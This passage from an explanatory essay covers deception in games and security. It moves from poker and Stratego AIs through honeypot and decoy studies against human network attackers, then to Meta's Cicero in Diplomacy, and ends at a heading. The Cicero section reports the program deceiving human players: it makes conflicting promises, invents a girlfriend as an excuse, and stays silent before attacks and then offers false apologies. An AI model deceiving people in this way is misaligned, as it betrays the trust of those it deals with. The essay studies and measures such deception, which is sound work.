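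Zinkevich and colleagues cut limit hold'em to about 1.6 trillion states by treating similar cards as identical, then ran their algorithm for two billion rounds in under 14 days. In this simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy. An opponent in the full game might do better by exploiting differences between cards that the simplification ignored. CFR+, a faster version of the algorithm, solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015, and Johanson's doctoral thesis (2016) includes that work.

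### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which makes the game far larger. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, which beat four leading professionals over 120,000 two-player hands in 2017. Before the match, Libratus used counterfactual regret minimisation to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game. When a hand reached its later stages, Libratus solved a more detailed version of what remained and made sure the answer fitted the blueprint. It also used the opponents' bet sizes to find gaps in the blueprint. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed Libratus, the program repaired its own strategy instead of exploiting the opponents' mistakes because exploitation would have made it vulnerable if they changed their play.

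Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at rental prices. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain why Pluribus couldn't search ahead as a chess program does. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where one player chooses secretly before the other, a program that assumes its opponent will choose at random would find all three options equally good. It might then always choose rock, and a real opponent would learn to choose paper.

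In its search, the poker program Pluribus lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: its precomputed "blueprint" strategy and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Predictable play will usually do badly against at least one of them. Before Pluribus acts on the hand it has, it also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents could fold whenever it bet, so it balances those bets with bluffs.

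Brown and Sandholm first tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands in 12 days, against five people at a time from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout so that everyone could study everyone else's habits, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately cooperate.

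After a correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first test, with a standard error of 25, and 32 thousandths in the second, with a standard error of 15. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Facebook AI, which co-developed Pluribus, translates the first result into about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The tests are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Its results were fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests the professionals did not find a weakness to exploit.

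Elias thought its main strength was its mixed strategies. In AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), he says that people try to do the same but that most can't randomise perfectly and consistently.

### DeepNash

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and wins by capturing the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher rank usually wins. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a hold'em player can have only 1,326 private hands. Pluribus could plan for every hand it might hold, but no program could plan for every Stratego arrangement.

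In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues at DeepMind describe DeepNash, which neither estimated the opponent's pieces nor searched ahead. It learned by playing against itself, but ordinary self-play can go round in circles. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player keeps moving towards whatever works best at the moment, they can circle the equilibrium, in which both show heads half the time, without reaching it. DeepNash avoided this with three repeated steps:

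1. Change the rewards so that each player pays a penalty for departing from a reference strategy, and the opponent receives the same amount.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their strategies settle.
3. Make the settled strategies the new reference and start again.

In one matching-pennies example, both reference strategies show heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After the first cycle, one player shows heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent, and further cycles bring both towards 50 per cent. DeepNash applied these steps to Stratego with a neural network that learned to arrange the pieces as well as move them.

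DeepNash won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier programs. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from these games:

- DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, which ranks only 2, as if it were the 10, the highest piece. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy.
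- In another game, DeepNash advanced its real 10. The opponent apparently took the move for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it.
- DeepNash also moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would move a Spy. This helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

The second bluff hid strength, as passing with the King does in Kuhn's game. DeepNash also treated secrecy as an advantage in itself. In one position it had lost a 7 and an 8, but it had identified many of the opponent's best pieces while all its own remained hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won. These are selected examples, so they show that DeepNash could bluff but not how much bluffing contributed to its results.

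The Gravon result also overstates DeepNash's strength. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had already left the site. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

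### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, that does estimate hidden pieces and search ahead. It also learned from self-play, at first making large changes to its strategy under a strong penalty that kept its choices varied. Both the changes and the penalty shrank later in training. This schedule prevented the circling that DeepNash's method also addresses.

A separate belief network was trained on Ataraxos's games against itself, in which every piece's identity was known. It uses what a player can see to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. The self-play games include bluffs, so the network can learn how often a piece that advances like a 10 is actually weaker. Deception is difficult to detect because this rate is hard to estimate, but here the program can learn it from its own play.

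Before each move in a match, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to generate many possible versions of the opponent's pieces, with likely ones appearing more often.
2. It tries each candidate move in these versions and plays on for up to 40 moves, choosing the moves for both sides with its trained network.
3. It averages the predicted results for each candidate.
4. It raises the probability of moves that did well, with a penalty for departing too far from the trained strategy, and picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

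This took an average of 1.26 seconds per move. Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the belief network and assumed instead that the opponent had moved at random, the rating was 2,148. Estimating the hidden pieces therefore seems to account for over half the gain from search, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

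In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

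The researchers also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side and rewards bluffing more. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though the first 50 games had given him a chance to study a similar strategy.

Players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but used others that people consider too risky.

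*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) suggests that strong play with hidden information doesn't always need such elaborate methods. Its agent plays an online war game in which players see only part of the map. The agent learned from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors. During two months on the public ladder it ranked first in all ten weekly standings, and it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

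### Playing safe or modelling the opponent

The poker and Stratego programs all aim for a strategy that is hard to exploit, whoever the opponent is. A player can instead build a model of the particular opponent and exploit its habits. Kuhn's game shows what each approach can gain and lose. The table gives the second player's average winnings per hand, in eighteenths of a unit, if both players otherwise keep to the equilibrium frequencies above:

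| Second player calls with the Queen | First player always bluffs with the Jack | Bluffs a third of the time | Never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| A third of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds of the time | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 5 | 1 | −1 |

The equilibrium player in the second row always wins 1/18, but gains nothing extra from a reckless bluffer. A player who recognised the habit and called with every Queen would win five times as much.

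The first player can bluff with every Jack as bait. While the second player calls with a third of its Queens, this does not change the first player's average result. If the second player then starts calling with every Queen, the first player can stop bluffing and win an average of 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18. The bait backfires only if the first player is slow to notice the change, because it then loses an average of 5/18 per hand. This resembles the imitative deception that attackers can use against a learning defender. The second player can compromise by calling with two thirds of its Queens, which reduces both its possible gain and its risk.

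Learning an opponent's habits also takes time. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, tested learners as the first player in Kuhn's game. One of their fixed opponents called with 17 per cent of its Queens and bluffed with 20 per cent of its Jacks. A perfect exploiter would win about 0.05 units per hand against it, while an equilibrium player would lose 0.06. A learner that estimated the two frequencies needed about 200 hands to come close to the best possible result. Another, which tried ready-made strategies and favoured those that earned most, had not reached that result after 900 hands.

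Partial exploitation was much quicker. Hoehn and colleagues found that using 50 hands to learn was reasonable in matches of up to 400 hands. A strong but mistaken initial belief about the opponent made the results much worse. The first player could learn without giving up the equilibrium's protection, because some equilibrium strategies, especially those that usually bet with the King, revealed the opponent's habits faster than others. But the opponents never changed their play, so the experiments measured the potential gains from modelling an opponent but not the risks.

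Larger games provide some evidence of the risk. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, possibly because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. When researchers removed the penalty that kept Ataraxos's search close to its trained strategy, its rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search, because it relied too heavily on opponents playing exactly as it would.

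The safer policy against an unknown and capable opponent is therefore to start from an equilibrium strategy and depart from it cautiously. Modelling the opponent is more attractive against a weak opponent who is unlikely to change strategy, or when the equilibrium strategy loses, as it does for the first player in Kuhn poker.

### Where the guarantees stop

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does, but games with more players generally lack this property. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players choose places on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player chooses its place from a different equilibrium, they will probably not be evenly spaced. Gibson (2013) proved that regret minimisation still eliminates some clearly bad strategies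 in games with more players, which is a much weaker guarantee. The evidence that Pluribus plays six-player poker well therefore comes from its results, not from a proof that nobody can exploit it.

Even in two-player games, large programs only approximate an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues consider computing the best response to a Stratego strategy intractable during training, so they could not directly measure how exploitable DeepNash was. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which provides useful evidence, but a program trained to beat it might find some he missed.

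These methods also need fixed rules and a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos finished 163 million games during training, and Sokota and colleagues hope for practical uses only in problems that can be simulated this way. The rules of poker and Stratego determine every possible deception. A player can move a Scout as if it were a 10, but can't add a forty-first piece or forge the result of a battle. Games played through conversation, such as Diplomacy, let players invent new lies. In war, the list of possible moves may itself be wrong, so a program that perfectly solved the game as French planners understood it in 1940 would still have left the Ardennes open.

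## Decoys tested on network attackers

Someone defending a computer network can add as many fake machines as the budget allows, whereas a Stratego player has only forty pieces. An attacker who gets into a network usually scans it first, sending messages to many addresses to find out what machines are there and what software they run. Decoys are fake machines that answer these scans much as real ones would. A honeypot is a fake machine that lures attackers so that the defender can watch what they do. Defenders also plant false files and passwords, and disguise real machines as something less interesting.

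Such deceptions can raise an alarm, waste the attacker's time or mislead the attacker about the network. The alarm is valuable because honest users have no reason to touch a decoy. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an intruder who will certainly touch a decoy, and one honest user in 1,000 touches one by accident. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so intruders cause about half of all alarms. In the polygraph example, with the same base rate, the figure was about one in 200.

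The simpler effect of a decoy is to waste the attacker's time, since an hour spent attacking it is not spent on a real machine. A decoy can also give the attacker false beliefs about other machines. An attacker who suspects that some machines are fake may leave a real server alone.

### Choosing a disguise

Pibil, Lisy and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks*, model honeypot placement as a zero-sum game. According to Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, each real machine has a value to the attacker, and the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot appears.

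Suppose a network has two real machines, one worth 10 to an attacker and one worth 6, and the defender adds one honeypot, which is worth nothing. The attacker knows all this and sees what each machine appears to be worth, but can't tell which one is the honeypot.

| Honeypot's disguise | Attacker sees | Average gain from attacking a "10" | Average gain from attacking a "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honeypot | 10, 6 | 10 | 6 |
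| Looks like the cheaper machine | 10, 6, 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Looks like the valuable machine | 10, 10, 6 | 5 | 6 |

The defender should make the honeypot look like the valuable machine, which cuts the attacker's best result from 10 to 6. The attacker then goes for the less valuable machine and never touches the honeypot. The honeypot has protected the most valuable machine without raising an alarm, so a defender who judged it by its alarms would wrongly think it useless.

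A naive attacker would pick one of the two "10s", gain 5 on average and set off the alarm half the time. An attacker warned about honeypots gains 6 and escapes detection, so the warning helps the attacker in this game.

A second honeypot should look like the less valuable machine. The attacker then sees two machines of each kind and can gain no more than 5. If both honeypots looked valuable, that limit would stay at 6. The second honeypot is worth much less than the first, which matters because believable honeypots are costly to set up and maintain, as Durkota, Lisý and colleagues point out. In larger versions, where the attacker is unsure what the real machines are worth, a linear program finds the equilibrium.

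Pawlick and colleagues also describe an extension in which the attacker can probe a machine before attacking, though the result may be wrong. If one probe of a "10" is right 80 per cent of the time, the attacker can pick out the real one with that probability and gain 8 on average. Below 60 per cent accuracy, the probe doesn't help because the lower-value machine is still the better target.

The defender can also deceive without adding decoys. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) describes a Cyber Deception Game in which the defender moves first and chooses how real systems answer scans. Suppose three real machines are worth 10, 6 and 2. If the first and last give identical answers, an attacker who knows the policy still can't tell them apart and gains 6 on average from attacking either, the same as from attacking the middle one. *Concealing Cyber-Decoys* combines the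 two approaches by letting the defender alter the features of both real machines and decoys, at some cost, to make them harder to tell apart.

Unlike these attackers, people may not maximise their average gain. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found that people facing disguised machines generally preferred certainty. If the less valuable machine in the honeypot example were worth 4, a calculating attacker would gamble on a "10" for an average of 5, but a cautious one might take the certain 4, gaining less but not setting off an alarm.

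### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), the largest controlled test of decoys on professionals, examined the effect of a warning. Its participants were red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weaknesses. On average, they had about four years' experience of breaking into networks and rated their skill at it 2.9 out of 5.

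Each person spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For half the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost the same way real machines did, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers also told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. The warning did not mention decoys.

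Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) report the main results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They analysed data from 123 of the 139 participants. They reconstructed what each person did from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and written reports. EternalBlue, in the third row below, is a well-known attack on a Windows flaw that the researchers had left unpatched on several machines.

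| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts from real machines, on average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| People seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys slowed the attackers down. Participants who faced them reported significantly fewer break-ins, sent less traffic to real machines and made fewer EternalBlue attacks. Thirteen people stole files without decoys present and 6 did with them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. Among commands that named a particular machine, 52 per cent named a decoy, which is roughly what random choice would produce, since half the machines were decoys.

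The alarms worked too. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

Some participants also formed false beliefs. In their final reports, equal numbers of people in the unwarned decoy group called the network secure and insecure, although it had the same weaknesses as everyone else's. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

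The warning changed how people behaved towards the decoys:

| Among people who faced decoys | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first decoy alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Decoys selected as targets in the main attack tool, on average | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds, on average | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Alerts for concentrated probing of one decoy, on average | 892 | 711 |
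| People who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that deception may work better when attackers know about it. They think the warned participants rushed to look for the deception, and one participant complained of wasting a lot of time this way. This plausibly explains why the warned participants triggered their first alert earlier and triggered more alerts.

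The fall in login attempts, shown in the lower part of the table, is harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as a sign that the warned group made less progress, but it could also mean that warned people were more careful with suspicious machines, which would be a success for the attacker. If selecting more decoys and logging in to fewer both count in favour of the warning, it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

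The evidence that the warning helped is weaker for attackers' progress against real machines, which matters most to a defender. The two decoy groups reported similar numbers of break-ins, 1.9 and 2.3. They differed more in EternalBlue alerts, but the significant difference was between the warned decoy group and the group with neither decoys nor warning, and the decoys alone could explain that. It is safer to conclude that a vague warning did not make the decoys less effective.

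The warning may also have been too weak to show how attackers act when they know there is deception. The researchers asked participants whether they thought there was deception on the network, and two raters scored the answers from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). Across about 65 answers, the average score was 3.6 with decoys and 2.2 without. Warned participants averaged 3.2 and unwarned participants 2.6, which was not a significant difference. Seeing decoys apparently made people more suspicious than reading about deception did. In an earlier pilot study, participants were told specifically to expect decoys, and this slowed their first moves instead of speeding them up.

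A false warning about decoys had no statistically significant effect on its own. Some people who faced no decoys blamed decoys anyway, and one reported spending most of the day on "rabbit holes that led me nowhere". The researchers suspect that the warning had no significant effect because the simulated network was too tidy. A real network has faults and oddities that a suspicious attacker could mistake for tricks.

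### What the design leaves open

Adding 50 decoys also doubled the apparent size of the network. The study had no group that faced 50 extra real but worthless machines, so its results can't separate the effect of deception from that of a larger network. A defender may not care which was responsible, but the distinction matters for deciding how realistic a decoy has to be.

The participants had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer. They worked without their teams and faced no consequences for setting off an alarm. A criminal who risked losing access to a network might respond more cautiously to a warning. Longer contests would also give attackers time to learn, as the observers of repeated routes did. But these decoys were simple, and commercial products that let attackers log in and look around might waste more of their time.

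The statistics also call for some caution, because the researchers made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space. One of the stronger-looking results, on attempts to use an administrator's account, is printed with a p-value of 0.003, but the published test statistic gives about 0.03 at best. Many different measures support the general finding that decoys impede attackers, so it doesn't depend on any one of these tests.

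*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, provides some independent support. It tested a different kind of deception, in which a computer intercepted certain commands and returned false output. Fewer participants completed a data-theft task when the deception was on, and those who did took longer. None of the participants had been warned about the deception, so the study doesn't show what happens when attackers expect it.

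### Aiming at attackers' biases

Ferguson-Walter later managed ReSCIND, a program at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to CyberScoop, the program invited teams to study hackers' psychological weaknesses and build software that exploits them. A ReSCIND "trigger" is meant to provoke a particular bias, whereas ordinary decoys mislead even an attacker who reasons perfectly from what the scan shows.

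GAMBiT, one of the ReSCIND projects, tested triggers on 61 skilled attackers in three rounds. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each attacker had two eight-hour days to steal data from a simulated business with 38 machines. Thirteen machines lay on the only route to the most valuable data. The first round (19 people) and the third (22 people) included triggers, and the second (20 people) did not.

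One trigger was a set of accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator powers. It targeted base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. Another was a note containing login details that offered a quick but risky way forward, alongside a slower, more reliable one. It targeted loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, on the theory that the slow route would feel like lost time. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, also describe folders full of files with memorable names and no value.

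Participants without triggers got further into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants in every round stalled near the start. The clearest result was that attackers wasted more effort in the third round, when triggers were present. They sent 50 per cent of their commands to machines on the useful route, compared with 68 per cent in the second round. Triggers were also associated with more intrusion alerts on one of the first machines attackers reached.

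The evidence for individual triggers is much weaker. The false administrator accounts did not significantly change how often attackers used such accounts or how soon they first tried to gain extra privileges. Altering a command so that it closed the attacker's session did not lead to more attempts to log back in. The note with login details did draw attackers towards the machine where it was stored.

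Even that result doesn't show that loss aversion was responsible. Trying a password that someone has left in a note is often sensible, so an unbiased attacker might do the same. To isolate the bias, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that found equally false material without the psychological design, but the group without triggers found no such material. The rounds also took place months apart, so other differences between them may have contributed.

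A second team, at Charles River Analytics, used a tighter design that compared each person with themselves. In each of its experiments, 34 people attacked a network twice for an hour, once with a trigger and once without. In *CIRCE Study 1* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), attackers easily gained access to a machine and then faced a threat of losing it. They stole fewer of the target files and made less progress. However, the hypotheses about the trigger had instead concerned how long attackers would take to secure a second machine and how long they would spend looking into the defender's threats.

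*CIRCE Study 3* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used fake files that looked like what the attackers were after and gave the real files misleading names. Attackers tended to take fewer real files and did not look for evidence that they were being misled. *CIRCE Study 4* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) first let attackers see honeypots, then made its most important servers look like them. The attackers spent more time on less important, undisguised machines. This method reverses the usual decoy and works only on attackers who know that honeypots exist.

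The trigger in *CIRCE Study 5* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) was an extra option clearly worse than one of the existing choices, which tends to make that existing choice look better. It significantly changed three of five decisions but had "little impact on the attack overall". Effects such as wasted time were stronger among more susceptible attackers. However, the software's measures of susceptibility did not predict how much the trigger would affect each person, so a defender could not rely on them to pick out those attackers.

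ReSCIND's own evaluators had similar difficulty. Sherouse's *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF* (2025) reports a hacking contest with 26 participants in which one challenge presented choices as potential losses. The group as a whole showed limited susceptibility, and the sample was too small to support or even examine most of the main hypotheses. Other teams recruited more widely. SRI's *Adaptive Security Through Cognitive Exploitation for Defense (ASCEND)* lists 327 participants from 59 countries in its contests, but gives no effect sizes.

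Overall, the ReSCIND results support planting false material more than tailoring it to a particular bias. The best results came from files, login details and servers disguised as something else, as ordinary decoys are. An attacker who has learned about one of these biases may also correct for it, but a well-made disguise doesn't rely on faulty reasoning, so it can deceive even a careful attacker.

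### When the attacker is an AI agent

All the attackers in these experiments were people. Attackers now also use AI agents, so it matters which results would carry over to an agent.

The alarm would probably still work against an automated agent, because it depends on contact with the decoy and not on the attacker's psychology. An agent that scans a whole network will touch the decoys just as a person does. But the warning may come too late to be useful. In the Tularosa study, the first alert came 12 to 21 minutes into a day-long attack, which left hours for a response. An agent that finished the whole attack in minutes would leave time only for an automatic response, such as cutting off the machine it was using.

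Wasting an attacker's time with decoys is likely to be less effective against someone running many copies of an agent than against a person working by hand, because the copies can work on different machines at once. The attacker then loses mostly money rather than time, and the amount depends on how much the agents cost to run.

False files might mislead a language model, since fabricated evidence did so in experiments by Wan and colleagues, although those models were judging claims rather than choosing what to attack. The human biases that ReSCIND studied are a less certain guide to how a model would behave. An agent might retry a failed attack many times, as some Tularosa participants did, but because of its training or instructions rather than frustration or a wish to justify earlier effort.

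The honeypot game gives a firmer basis for design because it requires no assumptions about psychology. If the attacker can't distinguish the honeypot from the valuable machine, it can't gain more than 6 on average, whether it is a person or a program. Probing the machines can raise that average. With one probe that is right 70 per cent of the time, the attacker gains 7. With five independent probes of that accuracy, following the majority is right 84 per cent of the time and raises the gain to 8.4. A decoy that is only roughly convincing would therefore be less useful against an agent that can run many more checks than a person. Against such an attacker, a few decoys that behave consistently like real machines may be more useful than many simple ones, although the simple ones would still raise the alarm.

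## Lies and their detection in Diplomacy

Unlike deception with network decoys, deception in the board game Diplomacy happens mostly in conversation. The game is set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one power and compete for 34 supply centres, the territories that count towards winning. A player needs 18 to win. On each turn the players negotiate privately, in pairs, and then all reveal their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are valuable, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

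These rules suit research on deception because researchers can compare each promise with the move that follows it, and because players have good reasons both to keep their word and to break it. In *Game Night*, Cunningham quotes Jordan Boyd-Graber, a leader of a DARPA project on the game, as saying that players make no progress without cooperating and can't win without betraying the people they cooperated with. The equilibrium strategies that protect a player in two-player poker aren't guaranteed to do so in a game with seven players.

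### How Cicero worked

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero became the first to play the full game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained its language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. On each turn, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts how every other player will move, from the board and from its conversations with them.
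2. It chooses the moves that do best against those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what it has said.
3. Its language model drafts messages that fit those moves and the moves it would like the recipient to make. It considers only recipient moves that would benefit the recipient or that already seem likely.
4. Filters reject drafts that are nonsense, that contradict the plan or that would worsen Cicero's prospects.

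Cicero repeats the prediction and planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and finally plays its latest plan.

The first step contains its defence against liars. A model trained on human games estimates how probable each move is after such a conversation. The planner then adjusts the estimate, making each move's probability proportional to

probability given the conversation × e^(value of the move to that player / λ)

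Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the chance that it will is 80 per cent based on the conversation alone. If λ is 0.1 and attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing, the chance of withdrawal falls to 60 per cent; if attacking would be worth 0.3 more, it falls to 17 per cent. The real calculation repeats this for several players, since the value of a move depends on what the others do. The more a player would gain by breaking a promise, the lower the probability Cicero assigns to the player keeping it, and it does this without ever classifying a message as true or false.

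The third step was meant to keep Cicero honest. The researchers labelled every message in the training games with the moves it implied, to teach the language model how words relate to moves. They produced these labels with a model trained only on conversations in which an automatic lie detector classified the players as truthful about their orders. Experts later rated 93 per cent of Cicero's unfiltered messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

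Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each negotiation. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The other players did not know they were facing a program, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had guessed.

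### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked with. Park and colleagues, in their survey of AI deception, reject this description, citing examples from Cicero's games. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany they could go ahead. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it had been on the phone to its girlfriend.

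Cicero's design leaves room for both kinds of falsehood. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, it used a model of what a human player would probably do, so it could make a long-term promise without having planned to keep it. The planned moves also did little to constrain its small talk, which the language model had learned from human players, so it could mention a girlfriend it didn't have.

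Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, maintains in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. But when it was about to attack someone, its honest drafts would have warned the victim, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not try it repeatedly on the same player.

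The silence is dissimulation, and Cicero planned it in a fairly strict sense. The filter estimates how the other players would act after each possible message and blocks any message whose effect on them would hurt Cicero. Its objective therefore includes the opponent's response, although nobody programmed it to deceive. The apology is simulation, and Zijlstra thinks that Cicero copied it from people, who often say this after a silence.

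Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that apologising also correlates modestly (0.18) among human players with gaining supply centres that year. This may be because players who have just seized a neighbour's territory have more to apologise for.

Deception in Diplomacy does not require language either. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, a Meta program for a version of the game without messages. It moved into one of his home territories, which usually means war, and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

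### Measuring broken promises

Selected examples can't show how deceptive Cicero was compared with people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew there were bots. They entered their intended moves before each negotiation, labelled their own messages as true or false, and marked incoming messages they thought were lies.

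A program translated messages into moves. It counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move but did not make it, and a persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

| | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages to Cicero that broke a commitment | 0.57% | 1.2% |
| Messages to people that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
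| Attempts to persuade people that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The persuasion result is fairly clear, but the deception result depends on whether deception is measured per message or per game, because Cicero sent about twice as many messages as a person did. The rates per game are nearly equal, as their counts work out to 1.3 broken commitments for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

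The detector was also right only about half the time when it reported a broken commitment. It looked only for moves that a player had agreed to but did not make, so it would have missed the silences and false excuses that Zijlstra describes. People admitted to 318 lies, but there is no comparable figure for Cicero, which did not label its own messages.

Human players admitted that about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they did not expect it to hold a grudge.

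Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of its messages. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an average of 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Conversation may matter more against people, since Cicero persuaded them somewhat more often than it persuaded its own copies.

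### How well people spot lies

Most work on detecting lies in Diplomacy uses the dataset from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020). Players in twelve games labelled each message they sent as truthful or not, and each message they received as believable or not. About 5 per cent of the 17,289 messages were lies. A detector that called every message true would be about 95 per cent accurate but would catch no lies, so researchers report precision (the share of flagged messages that are lies) and recall (the hit rate).

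Peskov and colleagues' best model used the wording of a message, the conversation before it and the balance of power between the two players. It detected lies nearly as well as the players did, but that was a low standard. In the games with Cicero, for example, people told each other 45 lies, and the recipients spotted five. The recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders had labelled as something other than lies. Only about 3 per cent of their suspicions were therefore correct, and they were only about 1.6 times as likely to suspect a lie as any other message.

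### Offers that are too good to be true

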